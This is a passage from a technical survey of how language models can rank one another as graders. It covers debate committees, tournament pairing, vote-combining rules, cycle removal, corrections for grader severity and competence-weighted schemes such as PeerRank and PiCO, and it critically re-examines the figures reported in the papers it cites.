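With m at 0.1, the weakest model in this example must score below 60% to meet the condition. If the two stronger models are each right only half the time, no score is low enough. The method can still work when the condition is not met, because the proof assumes the least favourable overlap of correct answers. The researchers give an example in which the models score 80%, 60% and 40%. These scores just miss the condition, yet both stronger models correctly vote against the third.

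Shared mistakes are the main danger. If the only possible answers are yes and no, two models that are both wrong must agree, so a weak judge will favor other weak models. In simulated multiple-choice tests with few options, the triplet methods performed very poorly. Long answers can be wrong in more ways, but models with similar training may still make the same mistakes. The method also has little information for ranking models when they are all about equally good.

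The results on news summaries were better. Dhurandhar and colleagues used 3,000 articles and 40 models, and scored the rankings by rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. The full version scored 0.889 and the greedy version 0.885, so the full version's extra comparisons improved the ranking very little. A simpler method, which treated the most common two-word phrases in all the summaries as the correct answer, scored 0.805.

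They also used a single judge, Prometheus-2, a model trained for grading, to compare ten of the models. The triplet methods scored 0.835 and 0.841, and Prometheus-2 scored 0.806. This test somewhat favours the triplet methods because the "true" ranking came from comparing each model's summaries with a reference summary, much as the triplet judges compare other summaries with their own. Prometheus-2 was only asked which response was better.

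### Debates before a committee

In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use fewer graders and try to make each contest more revealing. A model acting as examiner writes questions in eight categories, including coding, role play and mathematics. The examiner is also a contestant, but its prompt does not mention this. Two contestants then debate each question over three rounds:

1. The first model answers the question. The second criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, which the first answers.
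2. The models exchange roles and repeat the process.
3. Each model criticises the other's earlier replies and asks another question for it to answer.

Both contestants see the whole exchange and can write private notes. The software cuts off replies at a length limit, so a model can't win by writing more. It chooses at random which model goes first.

A committee of five contestants then judges the debate. Its members are the highest-ranked models at the time, excluding the two debaters and any models from their families, so GPT-4 cannot judge when GPT-3.5 is debating. MMLU scores determine the first committee. Each member gives a verdict, reads the others' verdicts and votes again, and the majority decides.

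This is a narrower form of peer ranking than Decentralized Arena. Only the top five models can vote, and this committee judges debates that help decide which models will replace its members. Members can judge their closest rivals' debates, though not their own.

With nine models, the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena. After the researchers added six newer models, the correlation for all 15 was 0.921. For the original nine, it fell to 0.867 when the committee saw only the initial answers, without a debate. The researchers take this drop of 0.05 as proof that debates work, but it is small. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of nine models lowers the correlation by 0.017, so the drop is equivalent to three such swaps.

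Individual debates show how the method can help. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo both solved a problem about an infinite series, and the committee at first called it a tie. In the debate, GPT-4 Turbo explained the underlying theory better, and the committee changed its verdict. In another contest, Yi-34B miscounted the ways to arrange the letters of "LETTER". Claude 3 Haiku found the mistake and asked about "BANANA", and Yi-34B made the same kind of error.

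A debate also measures how well a model finds faults in another's answers, even though most users never ask a chatbot to do this. And the models can copy each other. In one role-play task, Command R+ answered in character and Claude 3 Haiku did not, but Claude began to do so in later rounds, so its later replies partly reflected what it had learned from its opponent.

### How early pairings affect the result

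Auto-Arena also reduces the number of pairs, using a method from chess. In a Swiss tournament, players meet opponents of similar standing and nobody is eliminated. Each of n models in Auto-Arena meets about log₂ n others, rounded up, which is four for a group of nine and seven for a group of 66. The designs' descriptions imply very different costs for 66 models and 100 questions:

| Design | Judgments |
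|---|---|
| Every model judges every pair except its own | 13,728,000 |
| Binary insertion, before re-ranking | at most 1,205,000 |
| Greedy triplets | at most 320,000 |
| Swiss pairing with a committee of five | 115,500 |

(The last row counts one vote per committee member. Voting again after a discussion doubles it, and the debates need many more replies from the contestants.)

With so few contests, each opponent has more influence on a model's rating. For example, when Zhao and colleagues added Llama-3-70B to their nine models, they used its MMLU score to choose its first opponent, Qwen-1.5. Llama-3-70B won, and its Elo score rose above GPT-4's, so it would have ranked first if the tournament had stopped there. It then lost to GPT-4, faced Command-R+ and Claude 3 Haiku, and settled in second place.

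Swiss pairing can correct a misleading initial order over later rounds. For the nine models, the MMLU scores that determined the first pairings had a correlation of only 0.564 with Chatbot Arena, yet the final ranking reached 0.917. However, each of those models met half of its possible opponents. In a group of 66, each would meet about a tenth, so a poor starting order could affect the final ranking more.

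A knockout tournament can identify the best model in few matches, but it ranks the others unreliably. Suppose that eight models enter, the draw is random and the judge never makes a mistake. The best model will win, but the second-best has a 3 in 7 chance of landing in the same half of the draw as the best and losing before the final, including a 1 in 7 chance of losing in the first round.

*Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) reduces this problem. In each round, it pairs answers to a question at random, and a judge scores both. An answer's final score is its average across rounds, so an answer that loses early can still rank above one that loses later. But an answer eliminated in the first round has only one score, while the winner of an eight-answer tournament has three.

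Seeding is the more common remedy. *SEAL* (2026) first asks a judge for a rough ordering of all the answers, then spreads the likely best ones across the draw so that they don't meet early. The table gives the rank correlation with full pairwise judging on four tests:

| Test | Seeded draw | Flat draw |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.57 |
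| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| BFCL-v2 (use of software functions) | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Seeding helped most on GSM8K, where capable models often give equally correct answers, so the draw is more likely to affect the outcome. But the bracket added little on HumanEval and GSM8K, since scoring each answer separately reached 0.95 and 0.81 respectively, almost the same as the seeded tournament.

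*ArenaRL* (2026), which ranks different attempts by an AI agent at the same task, suggests that allowing each attempt a second chance doesn't make up for a lack of good seeding. A tournament with a random draw, in which an attempt was eliminated only after two defeats, reproduced the ranking less well than a seeded single-elimination tournament with a similar number of comparisons.

All of these shortcuts assume that the results fit at least roughly into one order. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines judges that prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A. One rating per model cannot capture this pattern, and a model's rank then depends on which opponents it meets. The paper recommends that every model play every other, and also proposes a tournament with fewer matches that combines Swiss pairing with ideas from binary search. Because this tournament skips some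 opponents, it can reduce the dependence on matchups but not remove it.

The tournaments in these four papers rank model outputs without using the contestants as judges. In a peer ranking, the draw would also affect who grades whom. If contestants do not judge their own contests, each pairing removes two graders from the vote, and an early result can change the membership of a committee like Auto-Arena's.

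### Letting graders talk before they vote

Two randomly chosen members of Auto-Arena's committee gave the same verdict 53% of the time before discussion and 64% after reading one another's reasons, compared with 67% for human judges on MT-Bench. The discussion also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.883 to 0.917. With nine models, this is again a small change, equivalent to two swaps of adjacent models in the ranking.

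Higher agreement is weak evidence of better judgment when the graders have seen each other's votes. A grader might find a real error that the others missed, or it might follow another grader that sounds confident. Li and colleagues studied this more directly in 2023 with Peer Discussion, the second method in *PRD*. Two graders first judge a pair of answers separately and explain their choices. They then alternate responses for up to four turns, ending each turn with a choice of answer 1 or answer 2.

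The researchers tested this on LFQA, a set of 140 questions that call for long answers, on subjects such as history and economics. Each question has two answers, written by a person or by GPT-3, and experts had recorded which they preferred. The table shows how often the graders' choice matched the experts':

| Graders | First alone | Second alone | First speaks first | Second speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
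| GPT-4 and Claude | 72.9% | 67.1% | 74.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 72.9% | 57.9% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude | 57.9% | 67.1% | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4 and a more random GPT-4 | 72.9% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 75.7% |

Discussion helped the weaker grader in each pair far more than the stronger one. Discussion with Claude raised GPT-4's result by at most 1.4 points, or two questions out of 140. GPT-4 gained more from discussion with a copy of itself set to give more varied replies, although that copy was already the more accurate grader before the discussion. At least some of the benefit may therefore come from a second look at the answers, regardless of which model provides it.

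The models tended to keep their choice when they spoke first, and all three changed it more often when they spoke second. When speaking first, GPT-4 never changed its choice, and Claude did so twice, both times in discussions with GPT-3.5. Overall, GPT-4 kept its choice despite disagreement most often, in 174 discussions, compared with 94 for Claude and 76 for GPT-3.5.

Having the better grader speak first does not always improve accuracy, as it would if the first speaker simply prevailed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 3.6 points more accurate, a difference of five questions, when GPT-3.5 began. This may be because the second speaker also has the last word in a four-turn exchange. It is safer to conclude only that speaking order can change a verdict, so a fair procedure would vary it. Auto-Arena reduces the problem by having all five members write a verdict before any of them reads another's.

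Discussion reduced some biases. GPT-3.5 initially preferred GPT-3's answers to human ones 72.5% of the time, compared with 58.7% for human judges. After discussions with other models, that fell to 62.2%. GPT-3.5 had also favoured GPT-3's answer 14 points more often when it came first in the prompt, and discussion reduced this gap to about nine points.

A discussion between two graders can take six replies, enough for six graders to vote independently. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on 80 contests between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, with human verdicts as the standard. GPT-4 alone matched the human verdict 35.0% of the time, the discussion between GPT-4 and Claude 36.8%, and an equal vote of all the graders 43.8%.

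## Combining the judgments into one ranking

Giving every grader an equal vote is simple when they choose between two answers. When they rank more than two models, they put them in different orders, and a rule has to combine those orders into one ranking. The choice of rule can change the winner even if every grader's vote counts the same.

### Four contestants and five graders

In this constructed example, five graders rank contestants A, B, C and D from best to worst:

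| Graders | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D, A, B, C |
| 4 and 5 | B, C, D, A |

The obvious method is to average each contestant's positions. B averages 1.8, A 2.4, C 2.8 and D 3.0, so the order is B, A, C, D. The Borda count gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. B gets 11 points, A 8, C 6 and D 5. With complete rankings, the two methods always give the same order, because a contestant loses one Borda point for each place it drops. Averaging win rates is also equivalent to a Borda count, because a contestant gets one point for each pairwise contest it wins. B wins 11 of its 15 contests, a win rate of 0.73.

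Copeland's method compares contestants in pairs and ranks them by how many pairs they win. A contestant wins a pair if most graders prefer it, and a 5–0 win counts the same as a 3–2 win. A beats B and C 3–2 but loses to D by the same margin. B beats C 5–0 and D 4–1, and C beats D 4–1. A and B therefore tie with two wins each, and C and D tie with one each.

The Kemeny–Young method chooses the order with the fewest disagreements from the graders, counted pair by pair. For the order A, B, C, D, two graders disagree that A is better than B, two that A is better than C, and three that A is better than D. None disagree that B is better than C, one disagrees that B is better than D, and one that C is better than D. That makes nine disagreements, and every other order has at least ten, so A wins. Checking every order is easy with four contestants, because there are only 24, but 12 contestants have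 about 479 million.

Either A or B could reasonably win. Most graders prefer A to B, but two graders put A last, while none put B below third. B gains under Borda because those two graders also placed C and D between B and A. Without C and D, A would beat B 3–2 under all of these rules, so under Borda the presence of two weaker models decides which of the top two wins. Kemeny–Young can have the same problem. It ranks A first and D last, yet D would beat A 3–2 if B and C were removed.

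### Six models rank one another

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (revised April 2026) compares these rules on real verdicts from six 2024 models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers combined the models' rankings of the answers to each question, including self-votes, and measured the correlation between the result and Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

One of the ten question sets was GenOverall, for which they asked GPT-4 to write 50 general questions:

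| Method | Mean correlation per question |
|---|---|
| Kemeny–Young | 0.367 |
| Copeland | 0.342 |
| Best single grader (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 0.313 |
| Borda | 0.302 |
| Weakest single grader (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.024 |

Borda did slightly worse than the best single grader. Kemeny–Young's mean correlation was 0.054 higher than that grader's, but its correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.54 across the 50 questions, and on a quarter of them the correlation was −0.214 or lower. The standard error of the mean is therefore nearly 0.08, which is larger than the lead. A paired comparison, question by question, would be more precise.

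Some of this scatter is unavoidable because the human ranking is Chatbot Arena's overall leaderboard, which is the same for every question. The best model overall won't write the best answer every time, so even a perfect grader would often disagree with the leaderboard on individual questions.

The paper's appendix also gives different figures for GenOverall: 0.436 for Kemeny–Young and 0.371 for the best single grader. The highest figure there is 0.452, for Dodgson's method, which counts how many swaps of adjacent contestants in the graders' rankings a contestant would need to beat every rival. These discrepancies are a reason to be cautious about the exact values.

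More convincingly, Kemeny–Young scored higher than Borda on all ten sets, by 0.02 to 0.08, and higher than the best single grader on nine. The exception was CEval, a set of Chinese exam questions, where one version of GPT-4o scored 0.376 and Kemeny–Young 0.365. Comparing Kemeny–Young with the best single grader favours the single graders, since an evaluator would not know in advance which one was best. The best grader was always a version of GPT-4o, but the version varied between sets.

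To rank the models on a whole set, the researchers averaged the Kemeny–Young rankings over all its questions. Much of the scatter then cancelled out. The table compares the correlation of this peer ranking with that of a ranking by accuracy:

| Question set | Peer ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.941 | 0.319 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.919 | 0.932 |
| Creative writing | 0.914 | No answer key |
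| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.907 | 0.311 |
| CEval (Chinese exams) | 0.714 | 0.227 |

Accuracy did better than the peer ranking on MMLU, although the paper claims that the peer ranking did better throughout. The six models form only 15 pairs. According to the paper's rank correlations, the peer ranking put one of those pairs in the wrong order on GSM8K and four on CEval.

The choice of rule hardly changes the ranking for a whole set. The paper also reports each model's average position in its five peers' rankings. On seven of the ten sets, ordering the models by this average gives the same ranking as Kemeny–Young without self-votes. On the other three, only neighbouring models swap places.

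Leaving out self-votes changed the rankings modestly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o fell on all ten sets, by between 0.04 and 0.42 places on average. On GenMath, a set of mathematics problems written by GPT-4, it dropped from first to second, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers take these small changes as evidence that Kemeny–Young reduces self-preference. But a self-vote is only one vote in six, and on GenMath, leaving out GPT-4o's own vote would have moved its plain average by 0.11 places, compared with 0.27 under Kemeny–Young. The rule itself therefore does not seem to be what limits the effect of self-preference.

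The cohort is also narrow. If the three models from one company share a preference, half the votes will reflect it, and none of these rules can distinguish a shared preference from three independent opinions. In a further test, each grader ranked only three of the six answers, and the correlations stayed close to those from full rankings. The models in that test also came from two developers, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and DeepSeek.

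### When preferences go round in a circle

In the constructed example, most graders prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, although each grader's own ranking is consistent. With pairwise judgments, even a single grader's preferences can form a cycle.

Model judges often produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models compare ten answers by Llama 3 70B to the same problem. GPT-4o's verdicts contained at least one cycle for 64% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 38% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH. Yu, Liu and colleagues argue in *ELSPR* that such cycles fundamentally undermine a ranking's reliability.

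The percentages make GPT-4o's verdicts look more inconsistent than they were. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and a single wrong verdict can create a cycle, while random verdicts would almost always create one. The same model wrote all ten answers, so several were probably about equally good.

Hu and colleagues propose a method called PGED, for Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising. It handles each question in four steps:

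1. For every pairwise judgment, draw an arrow from the winner to the loser.
2. Add up the arrows from all graders. If three graders prefer A to B, the arrow from A to B has a weight of 3.
3. Remove the arrows with the smallest total weight that will break every cycle.
4. Rank each contestant by how many others it leads to along the remaining arrows.

The third step is the Kemeny–Young problem in another form, because the removed arrows are the votes that disagree with the final order. An exact solution can take too long for a large group, so PGED uses a shortcut. It puts any contestant with no remaining wins at the end of the order and any with no remaining losses at the front. If there is neither, it gives the next place from the front to the contestant with the most votes for it minus votes against it. PGED then deletes every arrow that points backwards.

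On the constructed example, the shortcut misses the best order. B goes first, with 11 votes for and 4 against. Among the other three, C has the largest surplus and takes second place. D then beats A 3–2, which gives B, C, D, A. This order has ten disagreements, only one more than the best order, but it puts A last instead of first. When the votes form a cycle, very different orders can fit them almost equally well. Publishing the pairwise vote counts with the ranking would let readers see how close it was.

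Hu and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose the n contestants have a true order and N graders each judge every pair independently, with a probability of error of 0.5 − ε. If PGED finds the exact solution in the third step, the probability that it recovers the true order is at least

1 − n(n − 1) × e^(−Nε²/2).

With ten contestants and an error rate of 20%, ε is 0.3, and this bound stays below zero until there are about 100 graders, but the experiments used three or four. The bound is very conservative, since about 25 such graders would produce the right majority on all 45 pairs at least 98% of the time. With three graders, the majority would be wrong on about 10% of pairs. The assumption of independence is harder to meet, and a bias that the graders share may produce no cycles for PGED to remove.

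For the main test of model ranking, four open models judged 30 contestants on the questions from AlpacaEval, an automated leaderboard. The table shows the rank correlation with AlpacaEval's own ranking:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Best single grader (Mixtral 8x7B) | 0.697 |
| Best single grader, cycles removed | 0.704 |
| Four graders merged, cycles kept | 0.707 |
| Four graders merged, cycles removed | 0.725 |

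Adding graders helped slightly more than removing cycles did. But each figure is an average over five ways of combining the rankings from separate questions, and the choice among those five made far more difference than removing cycles. PGED's results ranged from 0.666 to 0.772 depending on the method.

The standard of comparison is also weak. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the AlpacaEval rankings to GPT-4, so the test measures agreement with another model's judgments. Two of the four graders, Qwen1.5-72B and Qwen2-72B, were also among the 30 contestants, which makes this partly a peer ranking.

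A second experiment is better evidence that PGED improves judgments. Three small models picked the best of ten answers by Qwen2-72B, mostly on tests where the chosen answer could be checked automatically. The average score over five tests was 57.0 with PGED and 54.9 with the cycles left in. When Qwen2-72B judged its own ten answers, the average was 53.1.

### How a harsh grader can gain

A grader can be harsh to every contestant only if it gives marks. If every grader marked every contestant, including itself, a uniformly harsh grader would lower every average by the same amount. When a ranking excludes self-marks, that grader lowers every average except its own.

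Suppose 12 models write equally good answers and grade one another's. Eleven of them give every answer an 8, and the twelfth gives every answer a 7. The harsh grader receives eleven 8s, so it averages 8. Each of the others receives ten 8s and one 7, an average of 87/11, or about 7.91. The harsh grader comes first by 1/11 of a point, though its answers are no better. In a cohort of n models, a grader gains 1/(n − 1) of a point over the others for each point of extra harshness, which is half a point with three models.

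An advantage of 0.09 can matter when scores are close. In Agents-as-Peers, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek's model and Mistral Large finished within 0.03 points of one another. The higher-ranked models also tended to give lower marks, so the leaders may have gained slightly from this effect.

Self-exclusion can also go wrong with full rankings. A grader that ranks itself first leaves places 2 to 6 for the other five models, while one that ranks itself last leaves places 1 to 5. Unless researchers delete the grader's own place and renumber the remaining ones, its opinion of itself still affects the other models' averages. The peer averages in *LLMs Judge Themselves* have this flaw. They add up to 21.4 on GenOverall, but would add up to 18 if the places had been renumbered. Copeland and Kemeny–Young avoid the problem because they use only the order of each pair, and where a grader ranks itself does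 not change the order of two rivals.

### Separating quality from severity

The simplest correction for harsh marking is to subtract each grader's average mark from all the marks it gave. In the example above, every mark becomes zero and the 12 models tie, as they should. When every grader has marked all the others, this produces the same order as fitting the following model to the marks by least squares:

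mark = overall level + contestant's quality − grader's severity.

Subtraction is less reliable when marks are missing or graders see different answers, because a grader that receives weak answers will look harsh. Estimating the contestants' quality and the graders' severity together reduces this problem, because the fit accounts for which contestants each grader marked.

A more detailed version is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) credits to Linacre in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to language models. Adapted to the grading of answers, the formula is

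log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold(k),

where P(k) is the probability that the grader gives mark k. Difficulty belongs to the question, and the threshold measures how hard it is to move up from mark k − 1 to mark k. Suppose that quality minus difficulty and threshold comes to 1. A grader with a severity of 0 then favours the higher of the two marks by about 2.7 to 1, while for a grader with a severity of 1 the odds are even. The thresholds also let the step from 9 to 10 be harder than the step from 6 to 7, which simple subtraction ignores.

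*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits statistical models of this kind to the scores that people and language models gave to summaries. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate how hateful people's online comments were, and found clear differences in severity. Across a larger group of 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability. In that study, a more "severe" model less readily rates comments as hateful, so the correlation does not show that more capable models grade other models' answers more harshly.

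Their study also shows why agreement between graders is not enough. When asked whether a comment called for violence, the models agreed well, but the fitted thresholds were out of order, a sign that the answer categories were not working as a proper scale. The same check could show whether graders use all ten points of a 1-to-10 scale.

These corrections usually assume that a grader is equally severe towards everyone, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* warns may be unrealistic. Suppose a grader marks ten contestants fairly but takes a point off its closest rival. A correction for overall severity raises all 11 marks by the same amount, so the rival's mark is still a point too low relative to the others.

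## Weighting graders by their own standing

Even after a correction for severity, every grader's votes count equally, so in a cohort of mostly weak models, most of the votes come from weak graders. An evaluator could test the graders against human verdicts and give the better ones more weight, but would then have to pay for human labels again. Competence weighting avoids this cost by weighting each grader by its own score as a contestant, which the ranking already contains. The method relies on the consistency assumption, that models which answer better also grade better, but its formulas do not test this assumption.

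As in PageRank, the definition is circular. A's score depends on how much weight B's verdicts carry, B's weight depends on B's score, and B's score depends partly on A's verdicts. Such a definition can be solved by starting with a guess and applying the rule repeatedly. For example, the only number that is 3 more than half of itself is 6. Starting from 0, repeatedly halving and adding 3 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6. Similarly, competence weighting usually starts with equal weights, computes the scores, turns them into new weights and repeats until the scores stop changing.

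### Walsh's PeerRank

Walsh set out the basic rule in 2014 and called it PeerRank. Let A(i, j) be the mark, between 0 and 1, that grader j gives contestant i, and let X(i) be i's current score. The scores start as plain averages, and each round replaces them with

new X(i) = (1 − α) × X(i) + α × Σ_j X(j) A(i, j) / Σ_j X(j).

The fraction at the end is the average mark for i, with each grader's mark weighted by that grader's current score. The constant α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the scores move in one round. When they stop moving, each model's score equals that model's weighted average mark, and α no longer matters. Such a list of scores is called an eigenvector of the table of marks, which means that multiplying the table by the list scales every score by the same factor.

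On the three-model score matrix from the introduction, with win rates in place of marks, equal weighting gave A 0.617, B 0.533 and C 0.350. PeerRank converges to 0.648, 0.554 and 0.298. Each model's share of the vote is its score divided by the total, so A has 43.2%, B 36.9% and C 19.9%, compared with one third each under equal weighting.

The adjustment is much smaller when marks are close together, and *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* notes that peer ratings typically vary little. The published scores in Agents-as-Peers ranged from 7.67 to 8.66 out of 10. With those scores, PeerRank would give the top model's marks only about 13% more weight than the bottom model's.

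Walsh illustrates the rule with two types of grader. Good ones give 1 to each other and 0 to bad ones, while bad ones give 1 to everybody. He argues that the good graders keep a score of 1 and the bad ones fall towards 0. That is true only if the bad graders are not in the majority. With g good and b bad graders, a bad grader's score x must satisfy

x = bx / (g + bx),

which has the solution x = (b − g)/b as well as x = 0. With two good graders and three bad ones, the bad ones start at 0.6 and settle at one third. The good graders still rank higher, but the weighting does not silence a bad majority.

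### A reward for accurate grading

Nothing in the basic rule encourages a student to grade carefully. Walsh therefore added a third term, which gives grader i credit for marks close to the final scores:

β/m × Σ_j (1 − |A(j, i) − X(j)|),

where m is the number of participants, and the weight on the old score becomes 1 − α − β. A grader whose marks match everybody's final score exactly earns the full β.

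The effect is larger than it looks. Once the scores settle, each one equals

(α × weighted peer mark + β × grading accuracy) / (α + β).

Walsh set both constants to 0.1 in his simulations, so half of a student's grade came from grading. A student with a weighted peer mark of 0.6, whose marks for others are off by 0.1 on average, gets (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75. This may be a fair incentive for a class. In a ranking of language models, it would combine answering and grading ability in one number, and a model would lose credit if it were the only grader to notice a mistake. Walsh acknowledges that the method favours consensus and recommends it mainly for work with objective answers.

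He tested the extended rule on simulated students, usually in groups of ten. When the average true grade was 70 out of 100 and the group had at least five students, the rule's error was below 5 points and at most half that of plain averaging. But the simulation builds in the consistency assumption, because each student marks a question correctly with a probability equal to their own grade.

The simulation also favours the extended rule because random marking mistakes pull grades towards the middle. If everyone's true grade is 70, a student can expect an average mark of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58 out of 100. By a rough calculation, the accuracy term for such a student is about 0.84, and averaging the two gives 0.71, close to the true grade. Much of the improvement may therefore come from raising everyone's grade, which would leave a ranking unchanged.

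### Peer Rank on the three-model matrix

Peer Rank (two words), the version that Li and colleagues made for language models, uses pairwise judgments and makes the weights much more unequal. If W(r, c) is the win rate of contestant c according to grader r, each round computes

score(c) = Σ_r weight(r) × W(r, c).

It then turns the scores into new weights in two steps. The first, min–max scaling, stretches the scores to run from 0 to 1:

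scaled(r) = (score(r) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

The second divides each result by their sum, so that the weights add up to 1.

In the three-model example, A has the highest score under equal weights and scales to 1, and C has the lowest and scales to 0. B scales to (0.533 − 0.350)/(0.617 − 0.350), or 0.6875 before rounding. The three numbers add up to 1.6875, so the new weights are 0.593, 0.407 and 0. The table shows the rounds that follow:

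| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.617, 0.533, 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.593, 0.407, 0 | 0.698, 0.581, 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.570, 0.430, 0 | 0.692, 0.586, 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.564, 0.436, 0 | 0.691, 0.587, 0.222 |
| Settled | 0.562, 0.438, 0 | 0.690, 0.588, 0.222 |

C loses its vote after one round because min–max scaling always sets the lowest score to 0. This would have happened even if C had been only a hundredth of a point behind B. Adding a fourth model that scored even lower would give C its vote back, although C's grading would not have changed.

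C's score drops from 0.350 to 0.222 mostly because its own favourable vote of 0.60 no longer counts. A's and B's votes for themselves now count for more. A's final score of 0.690 is well above the 0.55 it received from B and the 0.50 from C. Li and colleagues argue that Peer Rank reduces self-preference because other graders balance each model's opinion of itself, but in this example it removes C's vote for itself and gives A's more influence.

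Peer Rank also has an Elo version, in which a grader's weight multiplies the size of each rating change. The weights average 1, so a verdict from a grader with a weight of 2 moves the ratings twice as far as one from a grader of average weight.

### Agreement with people on Vicuna80

Li and colleagues tested Peer Rank on Vicuna80, a set of 80 open-ended questions for which humans had judged the answers of five models from 2023. Peer Rank's weighted vote matched the human verdict in 67.3% of comparisons, while GPT-4, the best single grader, matched it in 64.3%. A weighted vote of GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 reached 66.6%.

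These figures do not separate the benefit of weighting from the benefit of having several graders, since both of the panels had weights. The contestants' win rates allow a better comparison:

| Contestant | Human verdicts | GPT-4 alone | Equal weights | Peer Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.822 | 0.856 | 0.749 | 0.802 |
| Claude | 0.689 | 0.709 | 0.662 | 0.685 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.389 | 0.340 | 0.393 | 0.376 |
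| GPT-3.5 | 0.314 | 0.342 | 0.375 | 0.346 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.286 | 0.245 | 0.320 | 0.290 |
| Average distance from human figure | – | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.015 |

Weighting brought the win rates closer to the human ones, but equal weights had already put all five models in the right order. GPT-4, grading alone, got one pair wrong, placing GPT-3.5 just ahead of Vicuna-13B. On the 80 contests between those two models, weighting raised agreement with people from 43.8% to 46.3%, a gain of two contests. In a further test with Vicuna, Zephyr and GPT-3.5, weighting corrected the order by moving Vicuna ahead of Zephyr, but by only four Elo points, compared with 58 in the human ranking.

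In the main test, GPT-4 ended up with 48.8% of the weight and Claude with 37.7%, so the "peer" ranking mostly reflected the judgments of these two models. Applying the formula to the published win rates reproduces both figures and gives Vicuna-13B about 8%, GPT-3.5 about 5% and PaLM-2 nothing. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 equally weighted graders, by the common measure of one divided by the sum of the squared weights.

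They were not clearly the two best graders. Claude had about seven times as much weight as GPT-3.5, but its verdicts matched people's less often (60.7% versus 62.1%).

Li and colleagues report that setting each model's weight on its own answers to zero made the results worse, apparently because the other graders scored GPT-4 too low and its high score for itself happened to offset that. In their table, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate of 0.856, and that vote made up nearly half of its final score. Removing it leaves an average of about 0.75 from the other graders, well below the human figure of 0.822. This is weak evidence for keeping self-votes in other cohorts, where the other graders may not underrate the best model.

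### What the convergence proof covers

A repeated calculation is useful only if it settles on an answer. Walsh's proposition shows that if the scores settle, they form an eigenvector of the table of marks. It leaves open whether they settle at all, though Li and colleagues credit him with proving that they do.

The appendix on Peer Rank relies on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which concerns tables of positive numbers. If each grader's row adds up to 1, repeatedly multiplying a list of weights by the table leads to the same result from any starting point. Rows of win rates add up to n/2 for n models, so dividing them by n/2 makes each row add up to 1. This is a good argument for Peer Rank on win rates, but the method also subtracts the lowest score in every round, which the theorem does not cover.

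The difference can matter when, for example, three models, A, B and C, each give themselves a win rate of 0.80 and the others 0.35. With equal weights, all three score 0.50, so min–max scaling divides zero by zero. If A instead gives itself 0.82 and the others 0.34, its average rises to 0.507 and theirs fall to 0.497. B and C now tie for the lowest score, so A gets all the weight in the next round and keeps it. The final scores are 0.82, 0.34 and 0.34, the same as those A gave. PeerRank would give 0.510, 0.495 and 0.495.

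If B or C were the slightly more generous model, it would take all the weight instead. The case is extreme, and the calculation settled without trouble on Vicuna80, but it shows that the guarantee does not apply to Peer Rank as Li and colleagues ran it.

### Learning the weights

PiCO, which Ning and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not fix in advance how a score becomes a weight. It searches for weights that fit the scores they produce. A contestant's score in the basic version is the total weight of the verdicts in its favour:

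G(j) = Σ w(s), over every verdict in which grader s prefers j's answer.

The software then adjusts the weights w to maximize the correlation between w and G, so that, as far as possible, the models with the most influence as graders are also the ones with the best results.

Ning and colleagues used 15 models, including GPT-3.5, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B, and assigned five random graders to each pair of answers. In their description, a grader may unknowingly judge its own answer, but the sum in their detailed algorithm leaves out those verdicts. The weights start at random values. After each search, the software removes the lowest-scoring model from the panel of graders, but not from the ranking. It then repeats the search with the remaining graders until it has removed about 60% of the panel. In the published rankings for Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, five graders remain.

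They compared the results with human rankings by counting inversions, the pairs of models that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so a random order would have 52.5 inversions on average. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| Peer Rank | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Learned weights only | 18 | 17.5 | 19 |
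| PiCO in full | 12 | 14.5 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 11 | 12 | 16 |

PiCO did better than Peer Rank on all three sets. It also beat PRE, which sets graders' weights by an exam with human-marked answers. PRE had 15, 17 and 19 inversions.

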